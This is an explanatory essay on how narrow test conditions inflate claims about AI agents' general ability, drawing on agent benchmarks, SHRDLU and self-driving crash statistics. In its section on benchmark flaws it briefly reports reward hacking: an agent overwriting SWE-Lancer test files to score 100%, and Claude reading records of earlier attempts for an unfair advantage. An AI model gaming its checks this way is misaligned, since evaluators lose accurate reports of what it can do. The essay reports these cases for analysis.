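# How narrow deployment domains inflate claims about general AI agent capability

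## What an AI agent is and what a claim about its ability covers

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence model together with the software and tools that let it act over many steps towards a goal. A system that reads a customer's email, looks up the order, issues the refund and writes back is an agent, while a chatbot that answers one question with one block of text is not. Companies and researchers mostly describe an agent's ability with a success rate, which is measured on certain tasks, in a certain environment, with certain tools and more or less human help. Readers, buyers and sometimes the builders then take that figure as evidence of general ability. This is sometimes justified, but in other cases the agent does far worse as soon as the conditions change.

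There is no agreed exact definition of an agent. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, compare two companies' definitions. OpenAI's covers "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's covers language models that direct their own processes and tool use. From their reading of earlier definitions, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024), in *AI Agents That Matter*, treat being an agent as a matter of degree. A system is more agentic if its environment and goals are more complex, it needs less supervision, and the language model decides more of what happens next. The lack of a clear definition causes practical problems. Lassiter and Bent cite a user study by Shome and colleagues in which some participants misunderstood when they had to take over from the agent.

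A present-day AI agent is built around a model, usually a large language model, which takes in text and often images and produces text. Ordinary software called the scaffold, or harness, supplies prompts, keeps a memory and connects the model to tools. Tools are functions the model can call, such as a web search, a command line or the refund function of a booking system. The environment is whatever the agent acts in, which can include files, websites, other software, people or a physical place. At each step, the model picks an action, the scaffold carries it out, and the scaffold adds the result to the text the model works from. This repeats until the agent finishes or reaches a limit.

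Anyone who tests an agent is testing a model and a scaffold working together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out in its definitions. Changing the scaffold or the tools can change the result a great deal, even if the model stays the same. Some builders narrow the agent on purpose. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) contrasts general-purpose agents, which have an open-ended range of tasks and broad tools such as a command line, with domain-specific ones, such as an airline support agent that can look up and refund tickets but cannot reach the internet. The narrow design is sensible because a company can specify in advance what such an agent may do.

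AI agents in late 2026 are strong. The evaluation group METR measures them by time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task typically takes people. The metric comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report that public models' AI research abilities are rising fast and becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR has added much longer tasks to its suite, and some capabilities are still improving exponentially. Models do less well at work that takes judgment. When they designed evaluations for METR's staff, the staff found none of them useful.

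### Benchmarks and deployment reports

Most figures about agents come from benchmarks. An agent benchmark consists of an environment and a task set, meaning the tasks plus the rule that decides success. Tau-bench, for example, tests customer-service agents. In its airline part, the agent receives the rules on tickets and tools for looking up and changing reservations, and a second language model plays the customer. The agent exchanges messages with the customer and calls its tools. At the end, a program called the grader compares the booking database with the state a correct solution would leave. The agent's messages to the customer do not decide success on their own. As Anthropic explains, an agent may say it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. The score is the share of attempts that pass.

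The share of tasks an agent completes also depends on how repeated attempts are counted, because a model's output varies from run to run. Suppose an agent succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt at a task. The chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, which developers write as pass@k, is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The chance that all k succeed, written pass^k, is p^k. An agent with p at 75% therefore scores 98% on pass@k and 42% on pass^k over three attempts. The number of attempts can also change the score greatly. Kapoor and colleagues note that AlphaCode, an early program-writing system, went from close to 0% on a single attempt to over 15% with a thousand retries and over 30% with a million.

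A deployment report starts from real use instead. A company counts what its agent did for customers or staff, such as tickets closed, code accepted or hours saved. The users chose the tasks and may have stepped in halfway, and often nobody knows what the right answer was. According to Anthropic's comparison of methods, live monitoring shows how people really use an agent and reveals problems that artificial tests miss, but it lacks known correct answers to grade against. The comparison also notes that automated tests can be run by the thousand and repeated exactly, but can create false confidence if their tasks do not match real usage.

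Benchmarks and company reports can give very different estimates of how long a task an AI agent can complete. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared task lengths extrapolated from benchmark scores with the figures that OpenAI and Google give for their internal work. At 80% success, the benchmark-based lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. These ratios are one commentator's rough estimates, because the calculation converts one benchmark scale into another and the tasks differ in kind. Still, noise alone is unlikely to explain gaps this large.

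### The five parts of a claim

If a company announced that its agent does 90% of office work, readers would know what that figure meant only if they knew which system the company ran, on which tasks, in which environment, with what tools and human help, and by what standard it judged the results.

| Part of the claim | What a reader is likely to assume | What the company did |
|---|---|---|
| System | The product on sale | Ran a larger model in a scaffold written for the test |
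| Tasks | Whatever office staff do in a month | Set 200 requests to schedule meetings, fill in expense forms or summarise documents |
| Environment | Any firm's software, files and colleagues | Set up a clean copy of one mailbox, one calendar and one expense system, with no other users |
| Tools and human help | The agent works alone, with what an employee has | Supplied a ready-made function for each form; had an engineer restart the agent when it got stuck |
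| Standard | A manager would accept the work first time | Counted a request as done if one of three attempts passed an automatic check |

Suppose 180 of the 200 requests passed. That would be a respectable result, but the company could fairly claim only that a special version of its agent, with an engineer on hand, completed 180 of 200 scheduling, expense and summary requests within three attempts in a copy of one office system.

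Omitting the standard hides how often the agent succeeds on its first attempt. If attempts are independent, a 90% success rate within three attempts is compatible with a first-attempt rate as low as 54%, which is what a customer who runs the agent once per task would see. The headline also omits the engineer's restarts. These are interventions, meaning human actions during a run that help the agent past an obstacle. Without them, some of the 180 would have failed, but readers can't tell how many from the headline.

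### Tested domain, claimed domain and inflation

The environment, task set, tools and human help under which someone obtained a result make up its tested domain. The claimed domain is the range of tasks and conditions that a statement about the agent covers, expressly or by implication. For the invented company the tested domain is three sorts of request in one copied system, and the claimed domain is office work. (Makers of self-driving cars have a formal term for the stated conditions in which a system is designed to work, the operational design domain.)

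Inflation is the amount by which the success rate in the tested domain exceeds the rate across the claimed domain. A little algebra shows what it depends on. Let T be the success rate in the tested domain and R the rate in the rest of the claimed domain. Let c be the coverage, the share of the claimed domain that the tested tasks represent. The rate across the whole claimed domain is then cT + (1 − c)R, and subtracting this from T gives

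inflation = (1 − c) × (T − R).

If the three sorts of request, under the test conditions, make up a fifth of office work and the agent succeeds at 40% of the rest, its success rate across office work is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 40% = 50%. The headline figure of 90% is then inflated by 40 percentage points. If the agent succeeds at 85% of the rest, the inflation falls to 4 points, though the test is equally narrow. A narrow test therefore inflates a claim only when the agent does worse outside it. How much worse depends on transfer, meaning success in a new domain that comes from ability gained or shown in another. The test understates the agent's ability if R exceeds T, but in practice nobody has measured R.

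Performance is the observed result, such as 180 passes out of 200. Capability is what the system can do under stated conditions, and a single run may be a poor measure of it. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published computational results. A researcher then found that the grader rejected "96.12" when the expected answer was "96.124991…", that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that some results were impossible to reproduce exactly. The same model scored 95% after these faults were fixed and it ran with a less restrictive scaffold.

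Generality is the breadth of tasks and conditions over which one unchanged agent performs well. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, treat it as a matter of degree. They start from a definition by Morris and colleagues, which counts the tasks on which a system reaches a target level of performance. On that definition, an agent's generality shrinks when the target rises, so a claim of generality should also state the target. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel separate generality from autonomy, the capacity to act without outside direction. On their scales from 0 to 5, a Waymo self-driving car rates 4 for autonomy and 2 for generality, while ChatGPT-3.5, a plain chatbot, rates 2 for autonomy and 3 for generality. An agent's ability to work unaided is weak evidence of how many other tasks it could do. Kapoor and colleagues also distinguish levels of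 generality, each with its own held-out test, which uses material the builders could not prepare for.

### Scores that are wrong about the test itself

Inflation is easy to confuse with benchmark flaws that make a score wrong even for the tested domain. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) based their Agentic Benchmark Checklist for finding such flaws on two conditions. Task validity means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the capability the task is meant to measure, and outcome validity means that the grader reports success if and only if the agent has solved the task. Of the ten popular benchmarks they assessed, seven had flaws in task validity and seven in outcome validity.

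In tau-bench, some customers ask for things the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and a good agent should refuse. A refusal leaves the database unchanged, so the grader passes any run on these tasks that leaves it unchanged. Zhu and colleagues noted that an agent that does nothing but return empty replies therefore passes 38% of the airline tasks. An agent built on GPT-4o, a capable model at the time, had scored 35%. Grading errors can also lower scores. In OSWorld, a test of computer use, changes to live websites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in the Chrome section, and one agent's score there was 28 percentage points too low.

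Cheating the scorer, or reward hacking, is a different fault, in which the agent acts to get a pass it hasn't earned. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid programming jobs, could overwrite the test files and score 100% without completing a single job. The researchers demonstrated that exploit, but agents also find exploits on their own. In some internal tests, Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage by reading records from earlier attempts. Contamination means that test answers leaked into the model's training data, so the agent may be recalling a solution when it seems to be working one out. The checklist calls on benchmark developers to take measures against contamination.

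All of these problems can occur alongside inflation, and fixing them may lower a score sharply. But the corrected score still covers only the same tasks. Outcome validity means that the grader's verdict reflects whether the agent succeeded at the task, and task validity means that success at the task reflects the capability the benchmark's designers had in mind. Neither condition shows that an agent with that capability also has the wider one claimed in a headline. An agent could schedule 180 meetings without cheating, under a perfect grader and with no leaked answers, and the company could still overstate the result by calling it office work.

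METR's time horizon is a good example because one of its main creators has written about how people misread it. In January 2026, METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. The tasks were mostly software and research problems. When METR applied the same method to visual computer use, where an agent works from what is on the screen, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models processed images poorly. Purely as an illustration, dividing the Opus 4.5 figure by 40 to 100 gives about three to seven minutes. Anthropic mentions that METR found several misconfigured tasks in the suite, which marked models down for following the instructions. A handful of bad tasks cannot account for a 40-fold gap, and these errors lowered the models' scores.

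Other misreadings concern the test conditions more than the subject matter. METR's tasks are self-contained, need no prior knowledge of a particular codebase, and include no back-and-forth with a human, whereas most human projects that last months involve other people. Some work is also worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, so a 50% horizon of five hours doesn't mean that a manager can hand over every shorter job.

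## The argument from success in one domain to general ability

A manager who reads that an agent succeeds 90% of the time, and concludes that it can take over the office's work, is relying on an argument that people seldom write out:

1. The agent succeeds at rate T in the tested domain.
2. The tested tasks represent the claimed tasks.
3. The environment is like the one in the test.
4. The agent will have the same tools and the same human help.
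5. So the agent succeeds at about rate T across the whole claimed domain.

If the four premises are true, the conclusion follows, apart from some chance variation. The premises need not be exactly true. For example, an agent that books meetings correctly will probably continue to do so after the company changes its logo. But the conditions that affect the agent's success must stay the same, and the people who run a test rarely have a full list of them.

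The argument from success in one domain to general ability starts with a success rate, so it fails at the first step if that rate is wrong. On tau-bench, for example, an agent that did nothing was credited with completing some tasks. Errors like this can be fixed within the test, by improving the grader or counting attempts more accurately.

A test can misrepresent the tasks an agent is claimed to handle by including them in the wrong proportions or by leaving some kinds out. Wrong proportions are much easier to correct. If an agent passes 95% of scheduling requests and 60% of expense disputes, it scores 91.5% on a test with nine scheduling requests to every dispute, but it would score only 74% in an office where disputes make up 60% of the work and scheduling requests the rest. Anyone who knows the pass rate for each kind of task and the office's mix of tasks can reweight the score. Reweighting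 can't account for a kind of task the test left out, because the agent's pass rate on it is unknown.

An agent's success rate on the same tasks can fall in a new environment. The drop can be large even if each step gets only slightly harder, since a task may take dozens of steps and one bad step can ruin it. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and the agent gets each step right 99.5% of the time in a clean test copy of an office system. It finishes about 90% of its tasks. If unfamiliar menus and half-filled records lower the rate per step to 97%, it finishes about 54%. These figures assume that steps fail independently and that the agent never recovers from an error, so the drop is smaller for agents that repair their mistakes.

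Human help can hide failures. If an agent finishes 70% of tasks alone and an engineer rescues two thirds of the rest, the test score is 90%, but a customer without an engineer gets 70%. The score might also be too low for a customer who supplies better tools than the testers did.

### How much a single score leaves open

If a test covers 30% of the claimed domain (c), and an agent succeeds on 90% of tasks in the tested part (T) and 50% in the untested part (R), its overall success rate is 62%. By the inflation formula, the headline rate of 90% is then 28 percentage points too high. If R is 95% instead, the overall rate is 93.5% and the headline rate is 3.5 points too low.

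Without a value for R, a score of 90% on 30% of the work only narrows the agent's overall rate to a range. The overall rate is cT, here 27%, if the agent fails at everything outside the test, and cT + (1 − c), here 97%, if it succeeds at all of it.

The width of that range is 1 − c, whatever the score. To narrow it to 10 points without assumptions about the untested tasks, testers would have to cover 90% of the claimed domain, which is rarely practical. So everyone who generalizes from a test makes some assumption about R. A reader who is confident that the agent passes at least half of the untested tasks, and does no better on them than on the tested ones, can narrow the range to between 62% and 90%, but needs grounds other than the score for that confidence.

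Coverage also depends on whether it is measured in requests or working hours. Three kinds of request might make up 30% of an office's requests but only 10% of its working hours. If coverage is measured in hours, the range widens to between 9% and 99%.

### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

Statisticians have a well-developed method for part of this problem. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a report on it, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3), by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues. The report distinguishes two quantities that evaluators often treat as the same. Benchmark accuracy is a system's performance on the fixed set of questions in a benchmark, and generalized accuracy is its performance on all the potential questions similar to those.

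Estimates of generalized accuracy need wider margins of error than estimates of benchmark accuracy, because a benchmark contains only some of the tasks its designers could have written. If an agent always passes the same 90 tasks on a 100-task benchmark and always fails the other 10, its benchmark accuracy is exactly 90%, with no uncertainty. But it might fail 6 or 15 of another 100 tasks of the same sort. If the original 100 are like a random sample of all such tasks, the 95% confidence interval for generalized accuracy runs from about 84% to 96%.

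Suppose an agent attempts each of n tasks k times. Let B be the variance between tasks in the agent's chance of success, and let W be the average variance between attempts at the same task. The estimate of benchmark accuracy has variance W/(nk), and the estimate of generalized accuracy has variance B/n + W/(nk). Extra attempts per task shrink only the W term, so evaluators need more tasks to shrink B/n. The choice between the two measures can change the result of a comparison between models. According to NIST's *New Report*, the institute's announcement of the study, two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

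Keller and colleagues recommend the generalized linear mixed model, which is common in other fields. In its simplest form, the model sets the log-odds of a correct answer equal to the AI system's ability minus the question's difficulty, and treats the difficulties as random draws from one distribution. They tested it on 22 leading language models and three question benchmarks. Its estimates of generalized accuracy were close to the plain averages and had narrower intervals. The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions about the data, some of which evaluators can check.

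Mixed models also separate variance between questions from variance between repeated attempts at the same question. The language models averaged roughly 83% on two groups of questions in the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark, one about simple tables of data and the other about whether arguments are logically valid. Success varied more from question to question on the table group than on the logic group, but was steadier over repeated attempts at the same question. This difference matters when choosing an agent because its owner can route tasks it reliably fails to a person, while random failures are harder to plan for.

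All of this concerns questions similar to those in the benchmark, as NIST says in its definition. If every task comes from one domain, adding more of them makes the estimate for that domain more precise but doesn't show how the agent performs elsewhere. In the example with 30% coverage and a 90% score, the overall rate could be anywhere from 25% to 99% after 100 test tasks, allowing for sampling error, and from 27% to 97% after 10,000. Fifty tasks drawn at random from the untested 70% would narrow the range far more. If the agent passed 25 of them, the estimated overall rate would be about 62%, plus or minus 10 points.

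### A specialist and a generalist with the same score

Suppose a specialist agent and a generalist agent each pass the same 180 of 200 office requests in a test. The specialist's builders wrote a procedure for each form in the test, and the agent passes only 10% of other office tasks, while the generalist passes 88% of those tasks. If the test covers 30% of office work, the specialist's overall rate is 34% and the generalist's is 89%. A buyer who sees only the test results cannot tell which agent produced them.

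Either agent was equally likely to produce this result, so it is no evidence of which one was tested. Someone who began by thinking the two equally likely should still think so after 200 requests, or after 200,000 of the same kinds. A single request from outside the test is much more informative, because the generalist is 8.8 times as likely to pass a randomly chosen one. One pass would shift even odds to almost 9 to 1 in the generalist's favor.

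Real buyers usually know more than the score. They may know that the builders wrote a special function for each form, which suggests that the agent is a specialist, or that the same model does well at unrelated work. A high score is also evidence of breadth if, among the agents that people actually build, the high scorers tend to be the general ones. Researchers have measured correlations between AI abilities to find out whether they are, but that evidence comes from many agents on many tests and could not have come from one agent's score on one test.

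### Why people make the inference

People generalize from one skill to others because this works well for judging other people. A driving test takes less than an hour on ordinary streets, but the licence also covers motorways, snow and unfamiliar cities. The examiner can test so little because a human candidate can already tell a child from a dustbin and has spent years crossing roads on foot.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise* (2015) that people are misled about machines when they infer competence from performance. Performance is how well a system does a particular task, and competence is the wider ability that a person who performed that well would have. His main example was chess. Programs on ordinary laptops already played better than any human by searching through possible moves, but they could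 not explain why a kind of move was good, and a learner could get only practice games from them.

Brooks gave a more everyday example in MIT Technology Review's *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (2017). If someone says a photograph shows people playing Frisbee in a park, a listener can safely assume that the speaker knows roughly how far a Frisbee flies and that Frisbees aren't food. Image-labelling programs of the time could produce the same caption but could not answer any questions.

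Brooks's examples have dated, since current models can caption the photograph and also answer the questions, and so largely have the wider ability he said was missing. His warning about the inference has lasted better, because models' abilities still don't go together the way people's do. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) counted the warning among the parts of Brooks's essay most relevant to the excitement over current AI. METR found a gap between models' performance on software tasks and on visual computer use. Nobody would expect that gap in a human programmer, who can fill in a web form as easily as anyone else.

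Human intuitions about which tasks are hard may also be a poor guide to what an agent can do. Keller and colleagues estimated how difficult each question in GPQA-Diamond, a benchmark of advanced science questions, was for the 22 models. The estimates were only weakly related to the difficulty levels that the question writers had assigned. NIST suggests that the questions that are hard for models may differ from those that are hard for people, or that the writers' labels may be inaccurate even for people. If the first explanation is right, a buyer has little reason to assume that an agent will manage the untested work just because it looks easier.

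### SHRDLU and the blocks world

AI researchers ran into this problem more than fifty years ago, with a program called SHRDLU. Terry Winograd's *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program* (1971) starts from the belief that a computer cannot deal with language reasonably unless it has some understanding of the subject. But nobody could give a program all the knowledge a person brings to a conversation, so Winograd chose "a tiny bit of the world to talk about", as he describes in *A Procedural Model of Language Understanding* (1973). He simulated a table with coloured blocks, pyramids and a box, and a robot arm to move them. The user typed English sentences on a teletype and watched the arm on a television screen.

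The conversations were very good. When the user asked for a big red block, SHRDLU first moved a green one off the top of it. There were three pyramids, so when the user told it to grasp "the pyramid," it asked which one he meant. The user defined a "steeple" as a stack of two green cubes and a pyramid, and SHRDLU built one. It could explain its actions, tracing the reasons back one step at a time to the user's request. It could also handle ownership to a limited extent. The user typed that he owned the blocks that were not red, but nothing that supported a pyramid, and then asked whether he owned the box. SHRDLU answered no, because there was a pyramid in the box.

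Winograd put "understands" in quotation marks when he described SHRDLU, and added that it applied to a limited domain. He also warned that a program's output can be deceptive, since a program may succeed because its author chose the problem carefully and a simple special-purpose solution will do. He thought two earlier programs, ELIZA and STUDENT, had impressed people for that reason. He hoped SHRDLU was different because he had designed it around the basic structures of thought.

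His colleagues at MIT made a general case for working this way. Minsky and Papert (1970), in *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1970–1971*, called such simplified domains micro-worlds, and freely admitted that almost every statement about them would be false of the real world. They compared micro-worlds to engineers' models. An engineer may begin by ignoring friction and calculate that a system offers infinite resistance to disturbance at a certain frequency. That result is absurd, but the engineer can infer from it that the real system has a resonance nearby, so he adds damping to the model and looks more closely there. Minsky and Papert hoped to build up a large collection of micro-worlds, with small theories of things like bargaining and flattery. They thought the knowledge required would be large but not endless, and that fewer than a million statements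 might be enough.

The engineer can learn from the false model because he knows which simplification produced the absurd answer and how to undo it. Nobody knew how to undo the simplifications in the blocks world, which weakens the comparison.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made a deeper objection in his introduction to the 1979 edition, reprinted in *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992). He began with ownership, drawing on an analysis by the AI pioneer Herbert Simon. SHRDLU tested whether someone owned a thing by checking whether it was labeled "owned". It could not look for a receipt or recall how it had acquired an object, and it treated a request to move its own box the same as a request to move someone else's. Ownership involves buying, lending, stealing and the law, none of which exist in SHRDLU's world of blocks.

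Dreyfus concluded that researchers could not build up the everyday world by enlarging and combining micro-worlds. Business and the theatre are also small worlds in a sense, but people can make sense of them only because they already share the everyday world. Someone who understands a sale, for example, already knows about promises, money and wanting things, a background that the blocks world lacks.

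He found a similar limit in computer vision. Adolfo Guzman's program SEE worked out which regions of a line drawing belonged to the same solid object from the corners where lines met. David Waltz extended the method to deal with shadows and cracks. The method did generalize, but only within drawings of straight-edged solids. It depended on straight lines meeting at corners, so it was useless for curved objects.

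Later events supported Dreyfus's view of SHRDLU. He quotes a 1973 proposal in which Minsky and Papert reported that attempts to add to the program had "not gone very far". According to a 1975 proposal he also quotes, extending such abilities to larger worlds had not been straightforward. Winograd himself later described the programs of that period as brittle. Dreyfus and Dreyfus write in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* that he lost faith in AI and went on to teach Heidegger's philosophy in his computer science course at Stanford.

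Dreyfus was less accurate about what machines could ever do. He held that common sense depends on having a body and growing up in a culture, yet language models without bodies now discuss receipts, loans and theft competently. He might well have denied that they understand any of it, but a success rate depends only on whether the agent does the task. But developers gave the models this breadth by training them on enormous amounts of human writing, not by assembling it from micro-worlds as Minsky and Papert had planned.

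Dreyfus's objection is stronger than the claim that R in the inflation formula was low. If ownership in the blocks world is not a simple case of real ownership, SHRDLU's correct answers had zero coverage of the claimed domain, and its score put no limits on the true success rate there. The same doubt can apply to a modern agent tested on scheduling meetings in a copied calendar with no other users. In a real office, colleagues decline invitations, move meetings and change their minds. If scheduling there always involves such people, the test contains no examples of it, and even a perfect score would be compatible with any success rate from 0 to 100%.

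## Operational design domains and the safety record of self-driving cars

California approves driverless cars only for a stated set of conditions, so companies that run them there have to write down where and when the cars are meant to work. Most people who test software agents don't have to do this. Engineers call the set of conditions the operational design domain, or ODD. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026) quotes California's legal definition of the ODD as the specific domain in which a system "is designed to properly operate", including the geographic area, road type, speed range, weather and time of day.

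SAE J3016, a standard from the engineering society SAE International, defines a driving system's operational design domain (ODD) as the operating conditions its builders specifically designed it for. ISO 34503, an international standard, provides a scheme for describing those conditions. Its main headings are scenery (such as road types and junctions), environmental conditions (such as rain and darkness) and dynamic elements (such as other traffic).

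Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving car project, runs driverless taxis in several US cities. In January 2026, it sent a letter to California's utilities commission and attached the operational design domain (ODD) that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had approved two months earlier.

| Attribute | Inside the approved domain | Outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Roads | Freeways, highways, city streets, rural roads, parking lots and driveways | Nothing listed |
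| Speed | All speed limits | Nothing listed |
| Weather | All rain and fog | Widespread snow or ice on the road |
| Time | Day and night | Nothing listed |
| Place | Mapped parts of Northern and Southern California | The rest of the state |

Waymo may narrow these limits for some or all of its cars at times, such as in bad weather or around certain road features. A car that meets conditions outside its current limits should be able to reach what the industry calls a minimal risk condition, which can mean pulling over in a safe place.

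An ODD describes the conditions a car's builders designed it for, so it resembles a claimed domain more than a tested one. Waymo's ODD included freeways, for example, but its published crash comparisons cover only other roads. An ODD also describes little besides the environment. It doesn't include human help, though a Waymo car in an unusual situation can request information from a remote worker.

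SAE J3016 also defines six levels of driving automation, numbered 0 to 5. Levels 4 and 5 differ in their ODD. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund, explains the levels in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). At Level 2 the car does some of the driving, but a human must stay alert and be ready to take over. At Level 3 the human can stop supervising in certain conditions, but must stay in the driver's seat and take over when the car signals. A Level 4 car does all the driving in certain conditions with nobody supervising. A Level 5 car would do so in all conditions, but none exists yet.

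A car can be driverless and still work only in a narrow range of conditions. A shuttle that only drives a loop around an airport could qualify as Level 4, the same level as a Waymo taxi that works across San Francisco day and night. The level describes who is responsible for the driving, but not how many kinds of road the car can handle. Tesla's Autopilot ranks lower, at Level 2, though owners can use it on freeways far from any city that Waymo serves. That is why Kasirzadeh and Gabriel could rate a Waymo car much higher for autonomy than for generality.

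### The mix of roads in Tesla's Autopilot reports

If a company compares miles from an easy domain with miles from a harder one, its system can look safer than it is. The best-documented case is Tesla, which in 2018 began to publish quarterly figures for the average distance between crashes. It gave one figure for cars with Autopilot on and another for cars that people drove themselves with only active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking. Tesla counted a crash when an airbag or other active restraint deployed. From July 2018 to March 2021, the crash rate with Autopilot averaged 43% below the rate with active safety features alone.

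For most of that time, Tesla recommended Autopilot only for freeways, where there are fewer crashes per mile. Goodall (2023), in *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*, tried to find how much of the 43% difference was due to the type of road. Tesla had not published the numbers he needed, so he took them from two studies of ordinary driving.

Researchers at MIT followed 28 cars, 25 of them Teslas with Autopilot, over 323,384 miles. About 93% of the Autopilot miles were on roads with speed limits of 55 mph or more, compared with 30% of the manually driven miles. Goodall treated these roads as freeways. He estimated how dangerous other roads were relative to freeways from a study that recorded 3,500 US drivers in their own cars between 2012 and 2014. After he weighted the sample by age, the crash rate was 386 per 100 million miles on freeways and 776 on other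 roads, or 2.01 times as high.

These numbers are enough to show what the road mix does by itself. Count each freeway mile as one unit of crash risk and each other mile as 2.01 units. The average risk per mile is then

Autopilot: 0.93 × 1 + 0.07 × 2.01 = 1.07

Active safety only: 0.30 × 1 + 0.70 × 2.01 = 1.71

If one driver of constant skill drove both sets of miles, the crash rate on the Autopilot set would be 37% lower. So the roads could account for most of the 43% even if Autopilot drove no better than a person.

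Goodall then estimated what both rates would have been on a typical US mix of roads, with 28% of miles on freeways. This raised the Autopilot rates by about 60% and hardly changed the others, since people driving Teslas themselves already had close to that mix. Autopilot's average advantage shrank from 43% to about 10%. It also varied a great deal, from a crash rate 32% lower in early 2020 to one 9% higher in late 2019. (The abstract of the preprint wrongly calls the two groups Level 3 and Level 2. Autopilot is Level 2 and the active safety features are Level 1, as the body of the paper has it.)

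The 10% figure is less certain than it looks because Goodall had to assume that Teslas also crash about twice as often off freeways, and he took that ratio from a broader class of crashes than Tesla counted. That class includes any crash serious or costly enough to report to the police. Drivers in the recorded study had 668 such crashes per 100 million miles, while Teslas with active safety features alone averaged about 49 of the crashes Tesla counted. For airbag crashes only, the same study gives 29 per 100 million miles on freeways and 26 elsewhere. With that ratio, the road mix would explain none of Autopilot's advantage, but the airbag rates are based on only about nine crashes, far too few to settle whether it does. Goodall also notes that Brad Templeton made a similar correction in 2020 using national fatality rates, and that it too substantially narrowed Autopilot's advantage.

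Drivers often switched Autopilot off to change lanes or leave a freeway, which are riskier than staying in lane. This could also skew the comparison between the two sets of miles. Tesla counted crashes within five seconds of switching off, but this would catch only some of the crashes during these maneuvers. Tesla owners were also older than the average driver, and adjusting for age raised the estimated crash rates by about 11%. The age difference matters for comparisons with the general public, but Goodall judged those impossible because Tesla's threshold for a crash was too unclear.

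Tesla now reports on a later system, FSD (Supervised), and separates highway from non-highway driving, which removes the crudest form of the problem. It mainly compares FSD with Teslas that people drive themselves, with and without active safety features, using crash data from the same fleet and recording system. But drivers still choose when to use FSD, and they may choose easier trips within each category. They also have to supervise it, so the crash rate reflects the car and driver together and doesn't measure how safely the car would drive alone.

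Tesla's comparison with the US average relies on more guesswork. Tesla divides national mileage by the estimated number of vehicles in crashes where at least one passenger vehicle needed a tow. Government data don't separate highways from other roads the way Tesla does, so the company applies the split among manually driven Teslas to the whole country. That could be wrong if other cars and drivers have a different mix of highway and city crashes. Tesla acknowledges that its assumptions may raise or lower the estimated US average, but considers the safety benefit undeniable.

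### Human benchmarks for the same streets

A company that records where its cars drive can make a closer comparison. Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Benchmarks*, all of them Waymo employees, estimated how often human drivers would crash if they drove in the same places as Waymo's taxis. They divided San Francisco, Los Angeles and Maricopa County, which includes Phoenix, into cells of about 1.3 square kilometres. For each cell s they took the human crash rate, λ_s, and the number of Waymo's driverless miles, m_s. The adjusted human benchmark is the average of the human rates, weighted by Waymo's miles:

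benchmark = Σ m_s λ_s / Σ m_s

Suppose people do 80% of their driving in quiet districts, at 2 crashes per million miles, and 20% downtown, at 6. Their overall rate is 2.8. A taxi fleet that splits its miles evenly between the two has an adjusted benchmark of 4.0. If the fleet has 3 crashes per million miles, it looks slightly worse than human drivers before the adjustment and 25% better after it.

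In San Francisco the adjustment raised the human benchmark by 10% to 47%, depending on the severity of the crashes. In Los Angeles the effect ranged from a 7% decrease to a 34% increase. The adjustment accounts for the fact that Waymo's taxis drive more in busy commercial areas, where people crash more often. It mostly helps Waymo, which designed it, but Waymo publishes its mileage by cell, so outsiders can repeat the calculation.

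The differences between cities are even larger. Awan (2026), in *Waymo research*, describes a Waymo study of human drivers in the 50 most populous US urban areas. On surface streets, Memphis drivers were involved in fatal crashes at 8.4 times the rate of Boston drivers. A single national average would overstate the risk in Boston about threefold and understate it in Memphis by about the same factor. Across all 50 areas, the fatal-crash rate was 2.3 times as high on surface streets as on freeways. This is close to Goodall's ratio, although his included many crashes that were less serious.

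Human crash rates also differ between cities' freeways. Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, in *From Stoplights to On-Ramps*, found that human drivers had 2.4 injury crashes per million freeway miles in Atlanta and 0.7 in Phoenix. A company that tested its cars on Phoenix freeways and compared them with human drivers in Atlanta could report a 70% reduction in injury crashes even if its cars were only as safe as human drivers.

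Crash risk also depends on the time of day. Awan reports from a second Waymo study that human crash rates between midnight and 4 a.m. were two to five times the average on weekdays and up to six times the average at weekends. Overnight driving makes up about four times as large a share of the total for Waymo's taxis as for people. The researchers compared 127 million miles of Waymo driving with human driving at the same places, hours and days, and estimated that Waymo had 359 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. Just over half of that difference came between 8 p.m. and 4 a.m., though Waymo's crash rate was lower than the human rate in every period studied.

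Waymo's latest figures, through June 2026, cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Its taxis had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the human benchmark of 3.77. The benchmark covers only surface streets. Waymo adjusts it for location but not for time of day, which probably understates the taxis' safety slightly because they drive more at night than human drivers do.

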